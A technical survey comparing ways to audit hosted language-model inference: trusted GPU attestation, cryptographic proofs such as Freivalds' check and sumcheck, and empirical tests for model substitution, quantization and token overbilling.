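# Auditing hosted language-model inference: trusted GPU hardware, cryptographic proofs and empirical tests compared

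## What an audit of hosted inference has to establish

Most people and firms that use a large language model do not run it on their own machines. They send text through a programming interface (an API) to a provider, a company that runs the model on its servers, sends text back and charges for the service. Running a trained model is called inference, and selling that work as a service is called hosted inference. Some providers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, trained their models themselves. Others host open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights (the billions of numbers that training fixes) so that anyone with enough hardware can run the models.

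For each request, the customer sees only the prompt, the reply and the bill. The provider claims that a particular model produced the reply, that it ran at a stated numerical precision, and that the number of units billed is correct. An auditor, who may be the customer or a third party, has to judge those claims from outside. Researchers have proposed several kinds of evidence. Trusted hardware can sign a statement, called an attestation, about the software loaded on it. A cryptographic proof can show, without revealing the model's weights, that a computation followed the stated program. Empirical tests compare the provider's replies with what the claimed model would have produced.

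### From prompt to bill

A language model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 100,000 entries. At each step the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, given the text so far. The serving software turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If there were only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.73 and 0.27. The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and begins the next step. Providers usually bill per token and charge more for output tokens than for prompt tokens.

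An honest provider samples its replies and may answer the same prompt differently each time, so the auditor can learn very little from a single odd reply. But the claimed model fixes a probability distribution over replies. Write *P*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the claimed model gives reply *y* to prompt *x*, and *Q*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the provider's actual system does. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) frames the audit as testing whether *P* and *Q* agree on the prompts that customers send. The auditor can find *P* by running the claimed model or using a trusted copy, but can learn about *Q* only from samples and, with some providers, log probabilities. Of the eleven APIs that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025, seven returned the log probability of at least the chosen token, and four (Amazon Bedrock, Nebius AI, Mistral and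 Anthropic) returned none.

A host's claim about its model can be tested only if it names the checkpoint (the exact released weights), the precision and the sampling settings, and in practice it often does not. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims about a checkpoint, a named variant and a whole model family, and reports that many public catalogues mix the three. Li, He and colleagues work for a vendor, QingCheng.AI, and their data come from its own monitoring service, so the sample is not a census. In that sample, 23 of the 29 providers offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in late 2025, and services offered under the same model name differed in context length, speed, protocol support and error handling. A host that advertises "DeepSeek-V3" without stating the precision has not clearly broken a promise by serving an 8-bit copy.

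### Three ways to depart from the claim

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, take three deviations from earlier work and treat them as the ones a profit-seeking provider would choose.

Model substitution means serving a different, usually cheaper, model than the one advertised. Cai and colleagues give the example of replacing Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, with the 70-billion-weight model from the same family. At two bytes per weight, the larger model fills about 810 gigabytes of accelerator memory and the smaller about 140, so the provider needs far fewer chips and does less arithmetic per token while charging the larger model's price. The substitute can also come from another family or be a fine-tuned variant of the right model. A provider might also substitute models for reasons other than profit, such as rerouting requests under heavy load to whichever variant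 has spare capacity.

Undisclosed quantization is a subtler practice in which the provider keeps the advertised model but stores its weights, or does its arithmetic, at lower precision than stated, for example in the 8-bit format FP8 instead of the 16-bit format BF16. Storing the weights in FP8 instead of BF16 halves the memory they need and often speeds up the computation. The model keeps most of its ability and *Q* stays close to *P*, so the practice is attractive to a dishonest host and hard for an auditor to detect.

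In token overreporting, the provider runs the right model at the right precision but bills for more tokens than the model generated. This raises revenue, whereas the other two deviations cut costs. A customer who can see the whole output can count its tokens, although the same string can sometimes be split into tokens in more than one way. Reasoning models generate long intermediate working before the final answer, and providers commonly hide this working while charging for it, so the customer cannot count those tokens. If a model produces 3,000 hidden tokens and the provider reports 4,000, then at ten dollars per million output tokens the customer loses one cent, and the provider gains $10,000 over a million such requests. The reply is the same in either case, so no comparison of *P* and *Q* over visible text can reveal the overcharge.

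*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) uses the term "quality downgrade" for a worse service and "quantity inflation" for a higher bill. The distinction affects the choice of audit method, because evidence of which model ran may not show how long it ran. Specialised audits of token counts exist, but *Token Inflation* (2026) describes how a dishonest provider can exploit weaknesses in the evidence these audits use to inflate the count undetected.

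The list is based on the assumption that the adversary wants money. Guo and colleagues therefore exclude a provider that spends extra computation to serve an altered model. A guarantee that rests on this economic motive would not cover the deliberate tampering some customers fear, such as a model secretly retrained to favour some product or opinion.

### Documented cases

The best-known measurement is now two years old. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sampled replies from 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as one provider serves it) for four Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024, and compared them with replies from the weights that Meta had published. Eleven endpoints differed. Only two of the companies had disclosed any optimization that alters the distribution of outputs. Some of the gaps were large: Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B lay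 about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model, does. The test could not tell why an endpoint differed, and quantization, watermarking or a wrongly implemented sampling setting would all have been enough. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies and one that passed every test; the paper discloses this.)

Hosts also differed on models other than Llama. In August 2025, *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) highlighted a benchmark by the firm Artificial Analysis in which the competition mathematics scores of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b varied by a surprising amount depending on the host.

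The evidence of substitution that looks deliberate comes from "shadow APIs", services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini without documenting where they get it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. It audited 24 endpoints at three of them with a fingerprinting tool, which sends crafted queries and looks for the known model whose answers are closest. Eleven of the 24 endpoints failed. One service charged the official price for GPT-5, but the tool matched its replies to GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

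Zhang and colleagues tested the fingerprinting tool in a controlled trial on endpoints whose true models they knew. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. At that false-positive rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints would be flagged by mistake on average, so the overall finding looks solid. The identity of any particular substitute is less certain. The two endpoints fingerprinted as GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics benchmark, which a nine-billion-weight model would be unlikely to do. The researchers say that a match is evidence of substitution but not proof, and that it does not establish what the operator intended.

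Their audit also found a discrepancy that fits none of the three deviations neatly. Gemini-2.5-flash had the right fingerprint at all three services, but its accuracy there on a set of medical examination questions averaged about 37%, against 83.82% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the services ran the advertised weights but switched off the model's reasoning or cut it short.

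A provider can also fail to deliver the advertised service by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that degraded replies from its Claude models in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and, after a routine load-balancing change, 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not fit the context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The third was a compiler fault in the step that selects the most likely tokens. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. This is the company's own account, but it is technically detailed, and Anthropic admits in it that its routine evaluations did not capture the problems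 users were reporting.

In late August 2025, a customer could not have distinguished these bugs from a cheaper model served under the same name. An audit can at best establish that the service differs from what the provider claims. Finding out why is a separate inquiry that usually requires the provider's records.

### Why two honest runs can disagree

If the same model always gave the same logits for the same text, an auditor with a copy of the weights could recompute them and demand an exact match. Real hardware does not behave so well, and the reason is rounding. Computers hold these numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits, and round after each operation. Take a machine that keeps three digits and has to add 1000, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1004, which rounds to 1000, and then 1004 again, which again rounds to 1000. If it adds the two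 fours first, it gets 8, and 1008 rounds to 1010. The inputs are identical, the order of addition differs, and so do the answers. (The exact sum is 1008, so both are wrong.)

BF16 keeps between two and three decimal digits of precision, and a logit is the result of a long chain of sums. Accelerators split each sum among many units that work in parallel, and the order in which the partial results are combined can depend on the chip, the software version and how many other customers' requests share the batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but Guo and colleagues point out that if a small error changes the choice of a single token, everything generated after it can diverge completely. Anthropic had a related problem in its own systems. Some operations ran at 16 bits and others at 32, which gave conflicting results for which token was most probable, and the most probable token was sometimes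 dropped from consideration.

An auditor therefore has to allow some tolerance, and a dishonest provider can try to keep its deviations within it. Quantization is the deviation most similar to the noise from honest computation, because lower precision also causes rounding error.

### Errors in tests, guarantees in proofs

The null hypothesis is the assumption that the auditor keeps unless there is strong evidence against it, here that the provider is honest and *P* = *Q*. Rejecting it when it is true is a false positive, which means accusing an honest provider. The probability of that mistake is the false-positive rate, and the auditor sets a ceiling for it in advance, commonly 5% or 1%. Statistical power is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when the provider has deviated, so the rate of missed deviations is one minus the power.

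A test's power, meaning its chance of detecting an altered model, depends on the kind of alteration and the number of samples. In simulations with the false-positive rate capped at 5%, Gao and colleagues reached a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, using an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts. A single test of that size would miss roughly one altered model in four, so passing it is weak evidence that a host is honest. Power also depends on the null hypothesis. For commercial endpoints, Gao and colleagues accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as honest and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both. This protected hosts that use a normal precision but reduced the test's power.

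Cryptographers ask for completeness, meaning that an honest provider passes with overwhelming probability, and soundness, meaning that a dishonest one fails with high probability. Guo and colleagues call a server α-dishonest if its output differs from the claimed model's on at least a fraction α of requests, and they set α at one tenth. Completeness corresponds to a low false-positive rate, but soundness is a stronger requirement than statistical power. A power figure applies to one particular alternative, such as an FP8 copy of a certain model, whereas soundness in the usual cryptographic sense covers any strategy the dishonest party might adopt within stated limits on its computing resources. A detection rate measured against a provider that made no effort to hide is therefore little evidence of how well the test would detect a provider that knows how it works.

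Several methods also need a commitment, which prevents the provider from switching to different data after the audit begins. The provider appends a random string *r* to the data *m*, such as the model's weights, and publishes *c* = Hash(*m* ‖ *r*), where ‖ denotes concatenation. A cryptographic hash function turns an input of any length into a short value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same value. So the provider cannot later produce different weights that fit *c*. The random string keeps outsiders from guessing *m* and checking the guess against *c*.

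A commitment by itself proves neither that the provider used the committed weights for a given reply nor that they are the right weights. For an open-weight model, the auditor can check that the weights are right by hashing the published file, if the provider reveals *r*. For a secret model, the auditor has no published file to hash, so the commitment shows at most that today's "GPT-5" is the same model as last month's. The customer still has to trust the developer about what that model is.

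### Four criteria and a first comparison

Robustness, the first criterion, means that a method keeps working when the provider adapts to it. Cai and colleagues describe several ways a provider can adapt. It can send a share *p* of requests to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one, so that the auditor samples from *p* times the genuine model's distribution plus (1 − *p*) times the cheaper model's. It can recognise well-known benchmark questions and use the genuine model only for those. It can also stop returning the log probabilities that an auditor relies on. Several large providers restricted a related feature after researchers showed how to reconstruct full logits with it.

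A method's hardware requirements are the chips it needs. Infrastructure agnosticism is broader and means that the method works with the accelerators and serving software a provider already has. Anthropic, for instance, serves Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs, so a method that ran only on certain Nvidia GPUs would leave its other chips unaudited. Efficiency refers to how much computation, delay and expense a method adds for the provider and the auditor.

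Guo and colleagues compare the three families in a table. The "GPU TEEs" in the table are trusted execution environments on graphics processors. The hardware isolates these regions so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter what runs inside them.

| Family | Robustness | Infrastructure agnosticism | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU TEEs | yes | no | yes |
| Cryptographic proofs | yes | yes | no |
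| Empirical methods | no | yes | yes |

Each of the three approaches fails one requirement. GPU trusted execution environments (TEEs) exist only on specific Nvidia hardware, so a provider using other chips would have to rebuild its infrastructure. Generating a cryptographic proof takes far more computation than the inference it verifies. Empirical tests lack formal guarantees, and a provider can adapt to evade them.

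Guo and colleagues drew the table to motivate their own method, which proves only a random sample of replies and gets three passes in a fourth row. Some of the marks seem too generous or too harsh. The middle column merges two of the four criteria, since its heading is about infrastructure but the accompanying text is about hardware requirements. Cryptography passes in that column and needs no special chip, but the provider would have to change how it serves the model. Guo and colleagues note that existing proof systems restrict the model to integer arithmetic, which current accelerators handle poorly. The failing mark for empirical methods is based mainly on tests of output text. Guo and colleagues discuss direct re-execution of a public model separately, and concede that it gives strong guarantees when the auditor has the weights. The fourth row also needs a caveat, because the prototype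 ran its proofs inside a trusted environment on an Intel processor. The comparison below tests the nine marks against what each family of methods has demonstrated.

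## The case for attested GPU hardware

Cai and colleagues argue more strongly for trusted hardware now than when they first published. In the April 2025 version, they treat it as a promising direction. In the revised version, they argue that the signals available to software are insufficient for reliable auditing and that TEEs are the only currently viable mechanism. Both versions are in circulation, so it matters which one a citation refers to.

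The revised argument for trusted hardware rests on the limits of the alternatives. An auditor who has only replies, with or without log probabilities, must use them to infer what the provider ran, and different causes can produce the same results. For instance, an 8-bit copy of the model and ordinary rounding differences can both shift the log probabilities slightly. Taking more samples measures the shift more precisely but does not identify its cause. Trusted hardware provides a signed record of the software and data that the provider loaded, so the auditor no longer has to interpret rounding differences.

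Guo and colleagues, who prefer proofs, ask that an audit add little overhead for honest providers and keep the model's architecture, weights and internal states confidential. Attested hardware meets both requirements well. It may also help with token overreporting. If the attested software counts the tokens and signs the total, the auditor can check the bill without seeing the hidden reasoning.

The word "only" is harder to defend. Dawn Song, who co-wrote the Cai paper, also co-wrote *IMMACULATE*, which appeared in February 2026 and proposes an audit that does not need trusted hardware. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) also calls TEEs the only viable method, but for protecting prompts and weights from whoever runs the machine. It rules out homomorphic encryption (computing directly on encrypted data), which can be 10,000 times slower and does not protect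 the integrity of the result. It does not consider zero-knowledge proofs of correct inference, the kind of cryptography an auditor would use. The case for attested hardware therefore has to rest on what the hardware can establish and how little overhead it adds.

### From a locked machine to a signed statement

Cloud servers usually run customers' software in virtual machines, which are simulated computers managed by a program called the hypervisor. Whoever controls the hypervisor can normally read and change everything inside them. A confidential virtual machine prevents this. Processors with Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP, encrypt the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never holds, and TDX also detects tampering with that memory. The provider can run an ordinary operating system and serving software inside without rewriting them, but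 the auditor then has to trust the whole operating system. Intel's older SGX protects a single process and a small supporting library instead, but Chrapek and colleagues found it much harder to work with.

When the confidential machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the machine's initial contents, called a measurement. Changing any byte of the starting software changes the measurement. A provider can still start different software, but it cannot then present the expected measurement.

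The GPU must be checked next, because the hypervisor chooses which device to attach and that device may not be genuine. According to *GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter*, a page by Phala, which sells such services, the GPU and its driver inside the confidential machine first authenticate each other over a standard protocol, SPDM. The GPU then signs a report on its own state, including its firmware version and whether it booted securely. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) explains that the GPU releases its session keys only after this evidence passes verification. From then on, all data and commands between the processor and the GPU are encrypted as they travel over PCIe, the link that connects them.

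To collect the evidence, the auditor sends a random number, called a challenge, which prevents the provider from replaying an old answer. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, describe what happens next on an Intel machine:

1. The confidential machine hands the processor a short piece of data of its own choosing, known as the report data.
2. The processor combines the report data with the launch measurement and a measurement of the TDX software itself, and adds a code that would expose any later change.
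3. A small protected program from Intel, the quoting enclave, checks that code and signs the result with a key that Intel has certified. The signed result is called a quote.

In the PAL\*M system, the GPU's signed token goes into the report data, so one quote covers both chips.

The auditor then checks the signatures against Intel's and Nvidia's certificates, looks for the challenge, and compares the measurements with the values expected of honest software. If the provider publishes its source code and a reproducible way to build it, anyone can compute the expected values by rebuilding the software and hashing it. Otherwise a third party that both sides trust has to inspect the code and publish the accepted values. A match is only as reliable as that inspection. If the approved software includes an option to forward busy-hour requests to another server, the measurements in a genuine quote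 will still match. Attestation also identifies the software without testing whether it works correctly, so a compiler fault like the one that degraded Claude's replies in 2025 could go undetected.

An attestation quote describes a machine but doesn't show that the machine produced a particular reply. A provider could show every customer the quote from one attested machine and answer their requests from cheaper ones. An encrypted channel that ends inside the attested machine can prevent this. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes a prototype in which the client and the protected machine first agree on a one-time secret key. The machine proves that it is a genuine H100 (an Nvidia GPU) in confidential mode, and every later message is encrypted, signed and given a number that cannot recur. For this to work, the evidence must also cover the machine's half of the key exchange, commonly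 by including a hash of its public key in the report data. If the provider then diverts a request to a cheaper server, that server receives only ciphertext it cannot read.

The channel also stops a provider from mixing genuine replies with cheaper substitutes, because the customer's software can check the machine at the start of every session and withhold the prompt if the check fails.

### Tying the weights to the signature

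None of this yet shows which model is running. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells inference inside such machines, explains that attestation measures the state of the machine at launch, and the serving software reads the weights from disk afterwards. If the attested measurements do not include the weights, the quote proves only that a certain program started on genuine hardware, shielded from the hypervisor. The customer's prompt may well be private, but the quote would be identical whether the program loaded the advertised model, an 8-bit copy or a model a tenth of the size.

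Tinfoil measures a commitment to the weights, together with the code that enforces it, because putting the weights themselves into the measured image would require a separate full image for every model. Its tool cuts the files into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each block to 32 bytes. It then packs 128 of those hashes into a new block, hashes that, and repeats until one hash remains, the root of what is called a Merkle tree. A 140-gigabyte model has about 34 million blocks and only four levels of hashes above them, so checking a block against the root takes only a few hashes. Storing 32 bytes of hash for every 4,096 bytes of weights adds 0.78% to storage, and the upper levels add very little, which agrees with the 0.8% that Tinfoil measured.

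The root hash goes into the kernel's startup settings, which the launch measurement includes. A standard Linux component called dm-verity then checks every block against the root hash as the serving software reads it. If a block does not match, the read fails. In effect, the quote shows that the machine cannot read altered weights from that disk, even though the processor took the measurement before the machine had read any weights.

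If a model's weights are open, anyone can run the tool on the published release and compare the resulting root with the one in the attestation quote. If the weights are secret, the root, like any commitment, shows only that the model has not changed. Tinfoil has a commercial interest in the design, but the tool is open source and the central claim does not depend on trusting the company.

The root covers only its own disk, so the auditor must also know that the measured software loads its weights from that disk and nowhere else. The measurements have to cover the serving program's settings as well as its code and the weights, because some serving programs can convert 16-bit weights to 8 bits while loading them. The files on disk would then match the commitment even though the model in GPU memory was quantized.

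Chantasantitam and colleagues pursue the same goal with a system that hashes the model and inputs as it loads them, runs the requested operation, hashes the outputs, and puts all these hashes into the report data before requesting a quote. The evidence therefore covers a particular piece of work, such as one chat session, as well as the machine's configuration. The customer can pass it on to an auditor who took no part in the exchange. They also checked the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a formal model of a protocol for attacks, and report that its guarantees hold under assumptions that include trustworthy processors and GPUs and no physical attacks. The extra work adds less than 11% overhead to common operations on an Intel machine with an H100. They say they aimed for low overhead relative to confidential computing on the same machine, so this figure probably comes on top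 of the overheads below.

### What Hopper leaves open and Blackwell adds

Nvidia introduced confidential mode with its Hopper generation of GPUs, the best known of which is the H100. Hopper protects the link between the host processor and the GPU, but Chrapek and colleagues report that it doesn't encrypt data in the GPU's own memory or traffic over NVLink, the fast direct connection between GPUs. A secure setup with several H100s therefore has to send traffic between GPUs through the host processor.

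The unencrypted memory is the smaller worry for an audit. The hypervisor cannot simply read it, and an attacker would need physical access to the chip package. According to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), Intel and AMD also exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the protection they claim for their processors.

NVLink matters more, because large models do not fit on one GPU. The card that Chrapek and colleagues tested has 94 gigabytes of memory. Llama-3.1-405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so it would need at least nine such cards, which exchange data at every layer of the model. Sending that data through the host is slow. Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for a model spread over several single-GPU confidential machines, compared with 40 without protection. Attestation on Hopper is therefore practical mainly for models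 that fit on one card, even though model substitution is most profitable for larger ones.

Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink. Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead on a server with eight B200 GPUs, each with 183 gigabytes of usable memory, enough for the 405-billion-weight model to fit on five of them. Chrapek and colleagues say that Blackwell also encrypts the GPU's memory, as do Asad and Grunseid, but neither group tested this. Asad and Grunseid state that they took the security guarantee as given and measured only its overhead.

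Some gaps remain even on Blackwell. In confidential mode, a GPU cannot exchange data directly with a network card, so traffic between servers must pass through the CPUs. Many large services process prompts on one set of machines and generate replies on another, which requires fast transfers between the two. Asad and Grunseid say this arrangement is harder to deploy in confidential mode, but they did not measure the slowdown. The older, cheaper A100 has no confidential mode, and providers that use other makers' accelerators would need another solution.

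### The cost in throughput

The basic experiment runs the same model with confidential mode on and off and compares tokens per second. Cai and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B on one H100 and lost 15.4% of throughput with a single request at a time and 2.9% with 64 at once. Chrapek and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, ran Llama-2-7B on confidential and ordinary H100 machines rented from Microsoft's Azure. Their losses fell from 7.5% to 4.4% as batches and prompts grew. Hazy Research, a Stanford group, measured delay instead and found that confidential mode added just under 1% with a model the size of Qwen-32B and inputs of about 8,000 tokens. The group warns that its code is an unaudited demonstration.

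The most detailed figures come from Asad and Grunseid's B200 server. In each comparison, they kept the host, disks and model files the same and changed only the confidential-computing settings.

| GPUs | Model and configuration | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-8B, serving software as shipped | 34–39% |
| 1 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched, ten prompt and reply lengths | median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
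| 4 | MiniMax-M2.7, patched, 2,048-token replies | 1.5% |
| 8 | MiniMax-M2.7, patched, 2,048-token replies | 2.8–3.6% |
| 8 | MiniMax-M2.7, patched, 256-token replies | 14.4% |

The overhead varies widely, but most of the variation can be explained. The GPU does arithmetic at nearly full speed in confidential mode. The overhead arises where commands and data cross an encrypted link, and it follows two different rules.

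Confidential mode first slows inference by adding a fixed delay to each command the processor sends to the GPU. Sending a command took 3.45 microseconds with the mode off and 15.7 with it on, a difference of about 12. Asad and Grunseid tested whether this delay explained the slowdown of the serving program vLLM running a nine-billion-weight model. vLLM sent about 185 commands at each step, which generates one token for every request in a batch. An extra 12 microseconds per command should add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. The measured step time grew from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds, an increase of 2.28.

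That is a loss of about a third of the throughput with eight requests in the batch. If *t* is the length of a step without protection and *c* is the fixed extra time, the share of throughput lost is *c*/(*t* + *c*). Larger batches and larger models lengthen *t* but don't change *c*, so the share lost falls. With *c* at 2.28 milliseconds and *t* at 20 milliseconds, the loss would be about 10%. On the H100, Cai and colleagues also found a large slowdown for a single request that shrank as the batch grew. Providers can also reduce *c* by using Nvidia's software to record a series of commands and submit them as one, which cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times in a synthetic test.

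The 34–39% loss in the first row has a related cause, but larger batches do not fix it. Serving software normally copies each new token back to the processor while the GPU works on the next step. In confidential mode this copy blocks everything else, so the GPU sits idle between steps. In the test, its utilization fell from 74% to 57% at the largest batch. The patch moves the copy to a separate thread. Asad and Grunseid summarise the result as a loss of under 1%, which slightly overstates the improvement. The patched figure comes from a 72-billion-weight model and the unpatched one from an 8-billion-weight model, whose steps are shorter, so any fixed delay causes a larger percentage loss. They also report that the patch cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as without protection, so the improvement seems real.

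The second overhead applies to every byte sent over the links between GPUs. Encryption reduced the bandwidth of plain copies over NVLink by 11 to 18%, depending on the method. For the operation in which GPUs pool their partial results, the paper gives a reduction of 10%, but the speeds it lists, 156 gigabytes per second against 185, work out at 16%. A larger batch does not remove this overhead, because it moves more bytes. The overall loss depends on the share of time that the GPUs spend exchanging data. They exchange most while reading the prompt and little while producing each token of the reply, so the loss is greater for short replies, and it reached 14.4% with 256-token replies. Using four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the loss while keeping 94% of the throughput.

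Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, a confidential-computing firm that would welcome their conclusion. However, they report their worst results and describe their configurations in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. The precision of the small figures is more doubtful, because most entries come from single runs, which vary by about two percentage points. Two series tested the same setting, with eight GPUs and 2,048-token replies, and measured losses of 4.8% and 1.1%. The figures of 1.5% and about 3% are more reliable because they are medians of five repeats.

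Independent support is strong for Hopper but thin for Blackwell. Measurements from Berkeley, ETH Zurich and Stanford all show modest performance overhead on a single H100 under load. Intel supported the ETH Zurich work, but the GPU tests in that work ran on a machine with an AMD processor. For several Blackwell GPUs working together, the setup that the largest models need, the other result that Asad and Grunseid cite comes from Nvidia itself.

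A provider of a small model may not need a confidential GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama-2 models entirely on Intel CPUs inside TEEs and lost less than 10% of throughput on a single CPU. For a seven-billion-parameter model with short prompts and small batches, the confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU, because it was expensive to rent and mostly idle. The CPU's cost advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128.

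Starting a server is also slower. On a fast drive, Tinfoil's block-by-block check made loading take about 80% longer when none of the files were already in memory. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, the encrypted path from processor to GPU was at least 15 times slower than the ordinary one, though this matters little once the weights are loaded onto the GPU. A provider that keeps a model running for weeks would hardly notice either delay, but one that starts and stops servers as demand changes would face both at every start. Asad and Grunseid did not time the attestation exchange itself. The total time it takes grows with the number of sessions customers open, not the number of tokens they buy.

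## The case for cryptographic proof

An auditor who accepts an attestation quote has to trust Intel and Nvidia instead of the provider. Supporters of cryptographic proof want an audit that doesn't require trusting any of them. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, lists four kinds of evidence that a server could attach to a reply: trusted hardware, re-execution by other parties, statistical fingerprints and a proof. Solberg argues that the proof is the only one that relies on cryptographic assumptions alone, and that anyone can check it later without the weights.

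Cryptographic proofs typically assume that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. A hardware guarantee also depends on the chip vendor's root keys and firmware, and on the chip's resistance to leaks through side channels such as timing, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*. In a dispute, a customer who stored a proof with the reply can hand both to a regulator years later. A customer can store an attestation quote too, but if someone extracts a signing key from a chip in the meantime, old quotes become hard to tell from forgeries. An outside auditor cannot check a closed model's replies by rerunning it, because only the developer holds the weights.

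The usual objection is cost. To judge whether it still holds, it helps to know what the provider has to compute.

### Turning a model into whole numbers

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. In Sable, the system that Solberg describes, the commitment is the root of a Merkle tree, as in Tinfoil's design. Each later proof refers to this commitment and shows that the committed weights produce the reply when applied to the customer's prompt.

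Proof systems do their arithmetic in a finite field, which here means whole numbers modulo a large prime *p*. Addition and multiplication in a field take little computation. Floating-point inference is poorly suited to this because rounding differences leave no single right answer to prove. Yoon, Zhang and Liao (2026), in *Bits Under ZK-LLM*, estimate that simulating floating-point arithmetic inside a proof could make the proof more than 1,200 times slower.

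Developers therefore replace the model with an integer version. They choose a scale for each group of weights, divide each weight by it and round. If the largest weight in a group is 2.54 and the integers run from −127 to 127, the scale is 0.02. A weight of 0.315 becomes 15.75, which rounds to 16 and stands for 0.32. The intermediate results (activations) become integers in the same way.

Working modulo a prime could let a provider pass off a wrong result, because numbers wrap around when they reach the prime. Modulo 7, for example, 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1, so the statement "3 × 5 = 1" is true in the field but false for ordinary integers. Sable's prime is about 2.13 billion. The longest sums in its ordinary layers combine up to 32,768 products of two 8-bit numbers and can reach about 529 million, so they cannot wrap around. Solberg had to establish such a bound for every operation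 in the model. Older systems used far larger primes, which avoid the problem but make each operation slower.

### Checking a matrix product with a random vector

Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of multiplying matrices, and checking a product is much easier than computing it. Suppose the provider claims that *AB* = *C*, where

- *A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]]
- *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]
- *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]

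The auditor picks a random vector, say *r* = (2, 3), and multiplies both sides by it. On the left, *Br* = (5·2 + 6·3, 7·2 + 8·3) = (28, 38), and then *A*(*Br*) = (28 + 2·38, 3·28 + 4·38) = (104, 236). On the right, *Cr* = (19·2 + 22·3, 43·2 + 50·3) = (104, 236), so the two sides agree. If the provider had changed the last entry of *C* from 50 to 51, the right side would have ended in 43·2 + 51·3 = 239 instead of 236, and the check would have failed.

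This test, known as Freivalds' algorithm, replaces a matrix multiplication with three multiplications of a matrix by a vector. For square matrices of width 5,120, the width of Qwen2.5-32B, direct multiplication takes about 134 billion scalar multiplications, while the check takes about 79 million.

The provider must not know *r* in advance, or it could construct a wrong *C* that passes. For example, when *r* = (2, 3), changing the second row of *C* to (46, 48) still gives 46·2 + 48·3 = 236. If the auditor picks the entries of *r* at random from the whole field after the provider has fixed *C*, a wrong matrix passes with probability at most 1/*p*, or about one in two billion for Sable's prime.

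### The sumcheck protocol

The auditor in this example holds all three matrices. In a real audit, *B* may contain secret weights, and even if the weights are public, the auditor would have to load all of them. The sumcheck protocol moves that work to the provider.

It begins by replacing each matrix with a formula. Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. The formula *A*(*x*, *k*) = 1 + 2*x* + *k* then gives the entry of *A* in row *x* and column *k*. The formulas for the other two are *B*(*k*, *y*) = 5 + 2*k* + *y* and *C*(*x*, *y*) = 19 + 24*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy*. They also have values at points that are not real rows or columns, such as *x* = 2. Two different matrices have different formulas, and these disagree at almost every point of a large field, so a comparison at one random point tests the whole matrix. The exchange runs as follows:

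1. The auditor picks *x* = 2 and *y* = 3. The provider's claimed product gives *C*(2, 3) = 100.
2. If the product is right, 100 must equal the sum of *A*(2, *k*) · *B*(*k*, 3) over *k* = 0 and *k* = 1, which is 5·8 + 6·10.
3. The provider sends the polynomial being summed, *g*(*k*) = 2*k*² + 18*k* + 40. The auditor checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The auditor picks a random *k*, say 4, and computes *g*(4) = 144. The remaining claim is that *A*(2, 4) · *B*(4, 3) = 144. It is true, because the two values are 9 and 16.

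With the false entry 51, *C*(2, 3) would be 106. The provider would have to send a different polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so the check at a random *k* in the last step misses the false entry with probability at most 2/*p*.

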